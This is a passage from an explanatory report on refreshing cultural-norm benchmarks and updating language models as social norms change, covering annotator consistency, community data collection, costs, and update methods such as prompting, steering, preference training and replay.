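Both groups should get the original scenario, language, answer options and instructions. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators tend to treat the examples in their instructions as a guide to what counts, so replacing a dated example with a modern one may change their answers. If the old instructions were poor, the maintainer can test an improved version on half the sample, as with a reworded survey question.

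Annotators' labelling also changes as they work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth, and they gave the same label more and more times in a row. Agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off, so a maintainer who tracked only speed would have missed it. Showing old and new items in a random order spreads such effects across both groups.

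Each annotator's answer goes into the item's record, and annotators need a way to say that neither reply fits. *Pak3H* (2026), a benchmark that adapts English material for Urdu speakers in Pakistan, marked samples without a majority as "conflicted" and sent them to a new pool of annotators. That made sense for deciding whether and how to adapt each sample. On a question about norms, however, asking new people until a majority appears would hide a real division in the community.

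### How often people change their answers within weeks

People sometimes change their answers too quickly for a change in norms to be the cause. Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. On average, 6 to 20 percent of a person's answers to a repeated choice differed from that person's usual answer. Two answers from the same person to the same choice would differ more often, up to about a third of the time for the least stable choices. Harder choices, with more considerations on each side, were less stable.

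Carelessness doesn't explain every changed answer. People who weighed more factors changed their answers more. Others relied increasingly on the one factor they cared about most, which could mean they were tired or had settled their view. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend asking people for their reasons. A one-sentence explanation on a few items would give a maintainer some of that information.

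An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked the same people the same kidney questions ten times in two weeks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who saw the same pair of model responses again after a delay also changed their ratings, by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

Given these findings, the maintainer can repeat a tenth of the items with the same people two weeks after the main round, to measure how often answers change over a short period. If 18 percent of answers change in those two weeks, and 20 percent had changed in the two years between the original round and the main one, the passage of time explains few of the changes. Their direction still matters, because random changes mostly cancel out, while a changed norm pushes answers one way. Few existing datasets have such a baseline.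 Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found that researchers rarely report how consistent individual annotators are, and argue that they should.

Too much consistency is also suspicious, since an annotator may be pasting items into a chatbot. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert reader with three families of language models. Each divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. Shvets proposes that labels as stable as the boundaries are a sign that a model produced them. Because the study had only one reader and three myths, such stability is reason to look more closely at an annotator, but not to reject their answers.

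### Telling a changed norm from a changed panel

In a small panel, one person can create an apparent trend. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a round in which a new annotator joined two returning ones. Agreement on whether an item contained stigma fell from 0.62 in the previous round, which had three experienced annotators, to 0.39. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7 percent of the items, and the other two in 30.0 and 24.7 percent. The average was about 40 percent for all three annotators and 27 percent for the returning pair. Anyone who saw only the averages might have concluded that people had become more sensitive to stigma.

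A maintainer with a larger panel can use a check from *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), which compared annotators from several English-speaking countries. The countries agreed on 79 percent of labels on average. To see whether individual differences could explain the disagreement, the researchers divided the annotators into random groups 100,000 times. Agreement between the real countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups, so nationality probably mattered. The maintainer can likewise pool the annotators from 2026 and 2031, split them at random many times, and see how often the gap between random groups is as large as the gap between the two years.

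That check rules out chance, but the two panels may still contain different kinds of people. The LACES data show how this could distort a refresh. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well known various national stereotypes were in their region. For their own nationality, positive stereotypes averaged 4.27 and negative ones 3.51. For other nationalities, both averaged about 3.5. A second panel with more Argentines would therefore report that flattering stereotypes of Argentines had become better known, even if nothing had changed.

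Comparing the returning annotators with the fresh sample narrows down the explanation.

| Returning annotators' overall answer | Fresh sample's answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | The norm holds, and any switching is ordinary inconsistency |
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | The norm has changed |
| Same as before | Changed | The sample has a different mix of people, or a new generation has different norms |
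| Changed | Same as before | The returning annotators have aged or learned from the task |

When only the fresh sample has changed, the maintainer can compare people of the same age and background. If 20-year-olds in 2031 answer as 20-year-olds did in 2026, the mix of the sample is the likely cause, and weighting can correct it. If they answer differently, a new generation has probably brought a new norm. The maintainer can also measure learning from the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared the labels annotators gave to the same texts before and after the main job. The interval was too short for norms to have changed much, so a difference would mostly reflect experience or inconsistency.

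### Keep, revise, split or retire

If an item's answers have changed no more than noise would explain, the item stays as it is, with the new date added to its record. If the norm has changed, the next version uses the new answer distribution.

The maintainer can split an item that turns out to contain two questions. Suppose people under 30 in Chengdu now favour asking about the depression by 70 percent to 30, and people over 60 favour the walk by the same margin. The overall result would be close to even and describe neither group. The maintainer could write one version in which the friend is 25 and another in which the friend is 65, or keep the item and record each age group's answers separately. The maintainer removes any item that meets the retirement rules, such as one about a messaging app that nobody uses any more.

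No maintainer of a cultural benchmark appears to have had people rejudge its items years later and then released revised answers. The studies that had people answer the same questions again cover periods from two weeks to some months, and their questions are about kidneys, sentiment or myths rather than local manners. The closest equivalent over a longer period is the survey of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues, but it asked different people from the earlier survey and did not involve testing models.

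### Adding items with the SCALE pipeline

Re-annotation can't find customs that are missing from a benchmark, so the maintainer needs new items to cover them. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline for collecting such items in bulk. Their collection, SCALE, lists dishes, clothes, festivals, landmarks, historical events, athletes and sports teams from 29 countries. They call the pipeline repeatable but report only one collection, so the effects of running it again have to be inferred from its design.

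The pipeline starts with a program that follows links in the August 2024 copy of Wikidata, a free, volunteer-edited database, to find entries connected with each country. This is inexpensive and covers all 29 countries. A rerun on a later copy would pick up new entries, but a new entry may only mean that someone has recorded an old custom, and a dish that nobody cooks any more will probably still be listed. The database also has little data on many non-Western countries, and landmarks and historical events, which hardly change, make up about 90 percent of the data collected.

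Next, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggests 30 items for a given country and topic, excluding those already on the Wikidata list. The program adds the suggestions to the exclusions and prompts the model again, for ten rounds and up to 300 new items. The exclusions push the model towards less familiar customs and avoid duplicates. In a rerun, however, if the program excluded everything from the first collection, nobody would review the old items or remove any from the list.

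The developers then rank the suggestions by how often they appear in web searches and send only the least popular 30 percent, 90 out of 300, to three people from the country. Obscure items are more likely to be made up, so this is a reasonable use of a limited budget for a first collection. It is less suitable for a refresh, because a garment that has gone out of fashion may still be common online. The developers also ask the annotators whether an item is part of the country's culture without specifying a period, so someone could truthfully say yes to clothes that only their grandparents wore. A refresh should check a random sample from the whole list and ask whether people still wear, cook or celebrate the item.

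An item needs only one "yes" from the three annotators, so regional customs that most of the country has never heard of can pass. If 20 percent of people would recognise a festival, it has a 49 percent chance of passing, compared with 10 percent if two of the three had to agree. But if each annotator wrongly says yes to an invented item 10 percent of the time, 27 percent of invented items also pass, compared with 3 percent under the stricter rule. The lenient rule also makes two collections hard to compare. With three new annotators, the same festival would have a 51 percent chance of failing the second time after passing the first, even if people celebrated it as much as before. Using a larger panel and storing the number of yes answers for each item would reduce this problem.

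Finally, Stepanyan and colleagues asked people in nine of the 29 countries, including Brazil and Japan, for food, clothing and festival items the other methods had missed. This produced about 200 new items per topic in the targeted countries. It is the most valuable step for a refresh because people can report a custom that began last year. But if later rounds surveyed only the same nine countries, updates for the other 20, such as Ethiopia and Peru, would depend on Wikidata and a model.

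### A refresh that contains the model's old picture

A model that supplies new items can only suggest what it has learned. In the survey tests, models reproduced only part of the change in a society, so a benchmark refreshed this way may be more outdated than its date suggests. Models trained on similar text would then score well on it because they share its outdated view of the society, and the mistake would be hard to see from the scores. If a maintainer uses a model to draft items, people in the community need to check that the items are current, including the ones that look familiar.

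Human writers also make mistakes. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticises questions with several right answers, such as what young Spaniards usually drink in nightclubs, and questions transferred from one country to another, such as what the Chinese eat at Thanksgiving. It also advises against testing facts that any model can learn from the web, and against naming the country in the question, since users rarely do so. These are good rules for new items. But the paper also rejects opinion surveys as a test of cultural alignment, arguing that what a group regards as its culture is often shared across classes and levels of education. A benchmark built on that view would omit many of the changing attitudes that a refresh needs to track.

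### Collections made with communities

Two projects cited in support of continuous maintenance collected stereotypes from people so that developers can test whether models repeat them. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) worked with local organisations in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa to interview 410 people by telephone. They set quotas for the main ethnic groups and interviewed each person in their preferred language for at most 15 minutes. Participants named stereotypes they knew and rated how offensive and how common each one was. The researchers collected 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 native languages.

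Telephone interviews reach people who don't type or use the internet much, but they miss those without a phone or a reliable signal. The interviewers wrote the answers down in English, except for those in Swahili, and linguists later translated them back. The interviewers noticed that the English versions often sounded less offensive, so a second round would have to record and translate answers the same way, or a change in translation might look like a change in attitude. The ratings are also a weak baseline for measuring change, because each comes from the person who volunteered the stereotype. To learn whether a stereotype is fading, a maintainer would have to ask everyone in a new sample about the stereotypes already on the list.

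Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) built the *HESEIA* dataset through a 2024 training course for high-school teachers around Córdoba, Argentina. The 370 teachers and 5,370 students, from 189 schools, wrote 45,416 sentences in sets that differ only in the group or trait mentioned, such as "a teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and the same sentence with "poor". In one exercise, teachers wrote sentences on a worksheet, folded it to hide their answers and passed it on, so that each could see how others judged the same sentences. The teachers also helped plan the lessons and write the consent form for students.

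The 245 teachers who finished the six-month course answered the same questions about AI before and after it, and became more sceptical of claims such as the idea that AI cannot discriminate. Their answers measure their opinions of AI and don't show whether the stereotypes remained current. The researchers did no follow-up after the course, and nobody outside the participating communities checked the sentences.

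LACES comes closer to a second round. It began with a small set of HESEIA entries and showed participants one pairing of a nationality and a trait at a time. Participants rated how well known each pairing was and could add their own, which others then rated. The program gave priority to entries with fewer than three ratings. In about 300 hours, 83 people from 15 countries produced 4,789 entries, whereas the researchers estimate that HESEIA took 8,535 hours. By their measure of originality, LACES yielded about 5.5 distinctive entries per hour and HESEIA 1.5, though much of the time in HESEIA also served as teaching.

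This combination of rechecking and collecting would suit a refresh. But only about a quarter of the entries in LACES received two or more ratings, and Ivetta and colleagues do not report whether the entries from HESEIA still held or how their ratings had changed. Bagheri Nezhad cites SCALE, SAFARI and HESEIA as suggesting that ongoing collection and community review are necessary. All three show that broader collection finds material earlier datasets lacked, but none measured the effect of a second round, so they give no evidence about how quickly such material becomes outdated or whether maintaining it improves a model.

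### Who answers, and what they get in return

The people easiest to recruit again tend to be young, urban and online. LACES took place at an AI conference and a hackathon, and 92 percent of its participants said they could read and write English. If each refresh recruits through such channels, the benchmark will track changes among these people and may miss changes in the rest of the country. Quotas help, but an older person who joins an online panel may differ from one who never would, so some answers should come by telephone or in person.

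Repeated requests can also wear out a community. A small group that researchers consult every year may reasonably stop answering if it never sees a result. SAFARI's participants received more than the local minimum wage. HESEIA paid its teachers nothing but gave them 36 hours of accredited training, teaching materials and meals, and two-thirds completed the course, compared with an average of 41 percent for similar courses in the region. This suggests that researchers can offer something useful other than cash, though it doesn't prove that the benefits kept the teachers involved, since they had volunteered. Researchers can also tell the community what changed as a result of its answers, which takes little extra work. The community may also want a say in how others use those answers.

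### A small budget

Suppose a maintainer wants to recheck 200 items in one city and add 50 new ones. For each item, 80 people answer online in 30 seconds each, and 20 answer by telephone in a minute each. Respondents earn 12 dollars an hour, the rate Keswani and colleagues paid, and interviewers earn 20. The other rates are assumptions.

| Work | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Online answers on 200 old items (133 hours) | 1,600 |
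| Telephone answers on the same items (67 hours) | 2,130 |
| Repeating 20 items after two weeks | 370 |
| Writing 50 new items, one hour each at 25 dollars | 1,250 |
| Answers on the new items, online and by telephone | 930 |
| Coordination and analysis, 120 hours at 30 dollars | 3,600 |
| Total | 9,880 |

This leaves out recruitment fees, taxes and translation. Telephone answers make up a fifth of all answers but more than half the cost of collecting them, so they are the most likely to be cut. Paying three online annotators per old item would cost only 60 dollars, but three answers are too few to show whether a norm has changed. Even 100 answers will reliably reveal only large shifts on a single item, so the maintainer should reserve some money to ask more people about the items that seem to have changed. At these rates, covering 20 places would cost nearly 200,000 dollars a round. By comparison,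 HESEIA's course cost 300 dollars per teacher, or about 111,000 dollars for 370 teachers, mostly from one region.

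## Update the model without losing what it already does well

Re-annotation gives the maintainer a new answer, but the model keeps giving the old one until a developer changes the model or the text it receives. The developer can do this in five places. The speeds in the table are rough.

| Place | How it works | Speed | Main cost | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer adds a line naming the country or stating the norm | Minutes | A few more words to process per request | Delete the line | Stereotyped answers |
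| Retrieved documents | A search program adds a current text to the request | A day, once the text exists | Keeping the collection current | Restore the old text | The text doesn't fit the situation |
| Internal steering | A program shifts the model's internal values while it answers | Days | Access to the weights | Switch it off | Weaker effect than a prompt |
| Preference training | Training makes the replies people now prefer more likely | Weeks | New judgements, computing and retesting | Reload the saved weights | The old answer survives, or other answers get worse |
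| Pretraining data | The developer trains further on newer text | Months | Computing | Reload the old model and lose everything learned since | Old text outweighs new, or general skills decline |

It makes sense to start with the cheapest change and move down the table only when it fails.

### What naming a country brings out

Models often have local knowledge that they don't use. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, the usual colour in English-speaking countries, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap.

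Researchers asked seven models questions that had one American and one local answer. In the explicit condition, the question was in English and began with a line such as "I live in Turkey". In the implicit condition, the question was in the local language, such as Turkish, and named no country, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The models usually chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often in the explicit condition. The largest gap, 68 points, was for the small multilingual model Aya-8B in Bengali.

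The two conditions also differ in language, so part of the gap may reflect weak Bengali. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates language ability from access to local knowledge by comparing general questions with local ones in both languages. Suppose a model loses 15 points on general questions when the language changes from English to Bengali, but only 5 on questions about Bangladesh. Its Bengali is poor, but the 10-point difference shows that using Bengali improves its access to local knowledge. Across 13 locales and about 80 models, the local language gave this advantage in nearly every setting. A developer whose model does badly in Bengali may therefore gain more from general training in the language than from new cultural data.

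Naming the country in the prompt improved localisation but reduced variety. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, and the versions were more alike when the prompt named a country. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in a version of Google's Gemma 2, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. A language model acting as judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the country was named.

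Steering reduces this loss of variety. The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activations for prompts with and without a line such as "I live in Turkey", averaged the difference, and added it to the activations while the model answered other questions. Averaged over four sets of questions, the model gave the local answer 59 percent of the time with no help, 73 percent with steering and 89 percent with the country named. In a separate test on stories, similarity was 0.331, 0.338 and 0.372 respectively. Compared with naming the country, steering achieved nearly half the gain in local answers with less than a fifth of the loss in variety.

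None of these tests compared norms from two dates. If a model doesn't use knowledge it already has, naming the country can fix this and keep working, as long as the developer retests it on each new model. But it can't update that knowledge, and the survey tests showed that adding a year to the prompt hardly helps. Steering has the same limit, because its correction comes from what the model has already learned about Turkey.

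### Stating the norm in the request

A prompt can also state the norm itself, for instance that people in Chengdu now send a message before phoning a friend. The model doesn't need to have learned this, and the maintainer can replace the sentence as soon as the annotators' answers change. But a system that covers thousands of norms has to pick the right one for each request.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained a norm generator that reads a situation and writes down the norms that apply. A second model, which they leave unchanged, uses those norms to write the answer. The training examples came from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. Each example described someone who was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it, so that the generator would learn to distinguish what people do from what others expect of them.

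The table compares this method with three others, all using the same small model to answer questions. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one of the norms recorded for the question.

| Help given to the answering model | Coverage, SafeWorld (%) | Coverage, CultureBank (%) | Correct on a social studies test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Keyword search for norms | 50.9 | 45.3 | 93.9 |
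| Fine-tuning on cultural answers | 58.8 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Trained norm generator | 76.8 | 81.6 | 97.7 |

The model did worse with keyword search than with no help. The collection it searched came from the same 610 norms, so it probably often lacked the right norm and the search returned an irrelevant one instead. A maintainer who uses retrieval should let the search return nothing when no norm fits. Fine-tuning improved the answers on SafeWorld but lowered the multiple-choice test score by 10.5 points, probably because the training examples were all open-ended.

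The evidence for training the generator is weaker than it looks in the table. Two people rated answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions. They found a recorded norm in 73 percent of the answers that used the trained generator and 75 percent of those that used an untrained generator shown three examples. This difference could be due to chance.

A single norm generator improved the SafeWorld answers of all 14 models that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a developer could update one component for a whole family of products. People can also read the norms it writes and spot outdated ones. But those norms come from the generator's training, so somebody has to retrain it when norms change. The reported experiments use fixed collections of norms and don't test whether the method still works after a norm changes.

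### Training on new preferences

If the model has to give the new answer without help, the developer must train it, usually on people's choices between two replies. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the usual methods ignore when people made each judgement, so an outdated judgement counts as much as a new one, and the conflict between them looks like random error.

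Their remedy is to multiply each judgement's weight in training by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the current period, $t$ is the period of the judgement and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With yearly periods and $\gamma=0.7$, last year's judgements keep their full weight and those from five years ago keep 24 percent of it. In their experiments this worked better than ordinary preference training when preferences changed, and equally well when they didn't. However, Son and colleagues created the changes artificially, by switching from one group's survey answers to another's or from one automatic scoring program to another, rather than following a single society over time. A uniform discount also wastes good data, because old judgements about stable norms lose as much weight as those about norms that have changed.

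Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for training language models repeatedly, describe the general problem as continual alignment. The developer wants the model to fit current preferences and keep the earlier behaviour that is still right. They express this as a quantity for training to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t})-\gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

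The first term is the model's error on current preferences. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes departures from the behaviour of earlier versions. The last term is optional and rewards the model for agreeing with a memory of earlier preferences, for example by replaying old training examples. Its weight, $\gamma$, is unrelated to the discount above.

Suppose 90 percent of people in Chengdu once thought it fine to phone a friend without sending a message first, and the model recommends phoning 90 percent of the time. Now only 30 percent think so. If cross-entropy (a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit) serves for both the error and the penalty, and there is no replay, training settles at

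$$p=\frac{q+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}$$

where $p_0=0.9$ is the old probability of recommending a call and $q=0.3$ is the new share of people in favour. Suppose also that people still think it fine to phone a grandmother without warning. Because the same weights produce both replies, assume that eight-tenths of any change in the advice about friends carries over to the advice about grandmothers.

| Strength of penalty ($\lambda$) | Recommends phoning a friend (should be 30%) | Recommends phoning a grandmother (should be 90%) |
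|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 66% |
| 4 | 78% | 80% |

No single value of $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, gets the model to give good advice about both friends and grandmothers. With a strong penalty, the model keeps most of its good advice about grandmothers but still usually gives the outdated advice about friends. With no penalty, it gives the right advice about friends but usually makes the mistake of telling people to message their grandmothers first.

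Replay, which mixes old training examples with new ones, can preserve what a model does well during an update if the developer chooses which old examples to include. For example, if norms about friends have changed but norms about grandmothers have not, the developer replays the old judgements about grandmothers and leaves out those about friends, which would pull the model back towards the outdated answer. The developer has to know which old examples are still valid, and a benchmark's change log shows this for the items it covers.

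### How much models forget

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined replay with other safeguards in a preference-training experiment. They trained a model on six datasets in turn and added a random 20 percent of each to a store of examples for later rounds. They also gave less weight to pairs the model already gets right. If the model favours the better reply with 90 percent probability, that pair's contribution to the error shrinks to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. They report that their method preserved earlier preferences better than existing methods did.

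The experiment didn't test cultural change. Its six datasets cover helpfulness, following instructions, avoiding harm and truthfulness, and the aim was to learn each without losing the others. When a norm changes, the developer wants the model to lose the old judgements. A random 20 percent would carry some of them forward. Another safeguard compares each new change to the weights with earlier ones and can shrink the part that overlaps. Reversing an old lesson probably changes the weights along much the same lines as learning it did, so this safeguard could weaken the correction.

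Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on ordinary tasks such as classifying texts. They trained the language model T5-Large on sequences of tasks and recorded how far its score on each earlier task fell from its peak.

| Method | Average final score | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Train one small add-on module on each task in turn (SeqLoRA) | 26.2 | 40.1 |
| Penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on (EWC) | 30.8 | 28.4 |
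| Learn task-specific prompts (LFPT5) | 50.7 | 14.8 |
| Give each task its own add-on module (O-LoRA) | 47.9 | 9.1 |

The order of the tasks also mattered. On one benchmark, the simplest method ended with an average score of 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in another, while separate modules ended with 65.3 and 67.0. If cultural updates behave the same way, updating a model for Chengdu and then Cairo could produce a different model from updating it for Cairo first. T5-Large is small and old by current standards, so the effects may not be the same size in newer models.

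Separate modules also suit cultural updates because the developer can replace the module that holds the advice for Chengdu and leave the rest alone. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar design, with safety rules in frozen layers and changeable preferences in small add-ons, but they list it as a direction for research. They also point out that most methods deal only with the decay of good behaviour, not with conflicts between norms. They found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment that includes such conflicts.

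After any update, the developer should run the whole benchmark and check the parts that were not supposed to change. In the phoning example, the version with no penalty would look perfect on a test that covered only friends.

### Cultural content in training data

Later training can affect a model's cultural behaviour even without a deliberate update, because most of that training concerns other things. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they contained cultural content.

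| Stage of training | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share falls steeply after pretraining, mainly because the later datasets contain so much mathematics and technical material, though not at every step. The comparison is rough because the pretraining sample gives small languages far more weight than they have in the full dataset, and for the later stages the researchers labelled only the users' messages. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

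A low share of cultural content isn't inevitable. Half the samples in PRISM, a preference dataset collected from people in many countries, had cultural content. A low share also doesn't prove that models forget what they learned earlier, and Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge later training overwrites. Their argument does imply a limit on prompting, because a prompt can't draw out a norm that was never in the data. If a norm changed after the developer collected the pretraining text, and the later training stages contain almost nothing about everyday life, the model has had little chance to learn the new one.

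Further training on cultural samples can weaken a model's other abilities while barely improving its cultural alignment. Sahu and colleagues further trained a finished model with 3.35 billion parameters on the 15 percent of an instruction dataset that had cultural content. Its score on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose by 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5.0. Much of the dataset was translated English prompts, so it may have contained little about other cultures. The researchers note that others have had more success with material made for the purpose.

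They got better results with a second approach, training an earlier version of the model on the whole dataset with samples labelled by topic, place, language and type of cultural content. Compared with the same training without labels, the NormAd score rose by 8.0 points and the mathematics score stayed level, but the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1.0 point. None of the labels was a date. Adding the year of collection might help a model distinguish old norms from new ones, but nobody seems to have tried this with cultural data.

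Pretraining on new text can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Chen and colleagues report that developers can usually preserve a model's general abilities by mixing 5 to 15 percent of the earlier material into the new text. For cultural updates, that portion should come mainly from subjects such as mathematics and grammar, because old discussions of family life would reintroduce the old norms.

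### Models that correct themselves or ask

Some researchers want the model to do more of the adapting itself. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) add several components to an existing model, which they claim allow "continual adaptation and self-correction". One component separates what a text is about from its cultural signals, such as honorifics or an indirect tone, and others combine these signals into an internal cultural profile. The system drafts an answer, infers a profile from the draft, and tries again if that profile differs too much from the first.

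With a base model of about 32 billion parameters, CALM correctly judged 83.7 percent of posts in a hate-speech test covering five countries, compared with 78.2 percent for GPT-4. On CultureAtlas, a set of true and false statements about customs, removing the self-correction step lowered CALM's F1 score from 89.1 to 85.3. But the step compares an answer only with the system's own profile of a culture, so if the profile is out of date, an outdated answer matches it and passes. The main experiments use fixed benchmarks, and Shen and colleagues leave modelling cultural change over time to future work. The system is "continual" in the sense that it can check each answer, but it doesn't learn new norms from the world.

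*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues against storing more and more norms. Its example is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who write to each other. When strangers with different habits arrive, its imitations fail. The octopus could stop at fixed intervals to listen and learn, but the strangers may arrive just after it has finished. It would do better to notice when a conversation becomes unfamiliar, keep it going and learn from it. The paper compares fine-tuning on cultural datasets to listening at fixed intervals and considers it only a stopgap, because there are too many groups and they keep changing.

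Two abilities would replace it. The first, variational awareness, means that the model can identify which things differ between groups, even without having each group's answer. For example, it should be uncertain about which side of the road people drive on until it learns the country. The second, explication and negotiation, means that the model states its assumptions and asks the user for missing information.

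Saha, Pandey and Choudhury tested the first ability in Llama-3.1-8B with 25 questions about customs in five countries. Naming the country should have made the model less uncertain, but it did so for only 24 percent of the questions about Iran and 48 percent of those about India and the United States, so this model had little of the ability the proposal relies on. The test was a small demonstration that covered differences between countries rather than changes over time.

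A better model could avoid some outdated advice by asking the user first. Before advising someone in Chengdu, it could ask whether their friends usually message before they call. This only works when the user knows the answer. A newcomer to the city may be asking because they don't know, and a program that screens thousands of posts for hate speech has nobody to ask. Even when the user can answer, the reply reveals one person's habits, which may differ from the group's.

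Changed norms are harder for a model to detect than foreign ones. A custom from an unknown group looks unfamiliar, but a question about phoning a friend looks the same as it did ten years ago, so a model that learned the old answer well has no cue that it may be outdated. Testing whether the model flags uncertainty in the right places requires current answers from people, and so a refreshed benchmark. Asking users could make refreshes less urgent for personal advice, but it would do little for moderation or for descriptions of a society. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury accept that models would still have to update what they have learned, and they suggest continual learning as one way to do it.

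The objection to fixed intervals is valid, but a refresh cycle with triggers already addresses part of it. The model could also flag conversations in which users reject its assumptions, and those flags would provide another trigger.

### Whether one correction can be enough

If a norm keeps changing, one correction is not enough with any method described here. Training and steering set the answer as of some date, and retrieval requires updating the documents instead of the model. Asking the user avoids storing the answer but works only in some conversations.

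Leaving a correction alone may also affect the people who use the model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate, while the user also learns from changing conditions. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, and we leave out social influence and random variation, their equations imply that the user's values trail behind by

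$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\rho}\right)$$

where $w$ is how quickly the user learns from conditions, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence and $\rho$ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. Take $v=0.01$, $w=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.3$. Without an assistant, the user is 0.05 behind. With one that updates quickly ($\rho=0.6$), the lag is 0.075, and with a slow one ($\rho=0.1$) it is 0.20. If the assistant never updates, the user falls further behind every year. These values are only illustrations, and Tomašev and colleagues tested neither people nor language models. The result also depends on their assumption that an assistant pulls users towards its picture of them. If that is right, an assistant that nobody updates can slow the change in norms that it fails to follow.

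Some norms change so slowly that they need rechecking only every twenty years or so, but developers replace their models much sooner than that. A correction made to the old model won't necessarily carry over to the new one, so the developer has to keep the judgements behind it, test the new model on the same items and apply the correction again if the model fails.

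## Check whether updates entrench the majority's answer

A developer who refreshes a benchmark and retrains a model every few years repeats any effect that process has on minority answers. If each round slightly favours the most common answer, that answer can become the standard without anyone choosing it. Bagheri Nezhad expects maintenance to help prevent this, but whether it does depends on what the maintainer records and how the developer trains on it.

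### One country in the world, one group in a country

A user in Singapore who asks for dinner ideas may get mostly American dishes because the model defaults to one country's culture, or only Chinese dishes because it defaults to one group's culture within Singapore. Adding Singaporean data helps with the first problem. But if the maintainer records only the most common Singaporean answers, the update strengthens the Chinese default and leaves Malay and Indian users no better off.

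In August and September 2025, Stepanyan and colleagues tested which countries appear in models' answers when the prompt names no country. They wrote five prompts for each of SCALE's seven topics, such as a request for a great spicy dish, and counted the answers that mentioned items from each of SCALE's 29 countries. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a country's items, averaged over the topics.

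| Country | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Argentina | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| China | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Indonesia | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Nigeria | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Armenia | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Population doesn't explain the ranking. Indonesia has about six times as many people as Argentina but appeared less than a fifth as often. The American lead was largest for sports, but GPT-4o mentioned Indian festivals slightly more often than American ones, and Gemini mentioned no American clothing. The exact figures deserve little weight because the prompts were in English and countries with more items listed in SCALE had more chances of a match. The test also treats each country as a unit, so it can't detect whether one group dominates within a country.

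### Most benchmarks accept one answer

A common answer can become a standard in several steps. A maintainer records it in a benchmark's answer key, and a developer trains a model to give it. Other developers use the same benchmark to choose between models, and the models' replies end up in public text and in the next round of data. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

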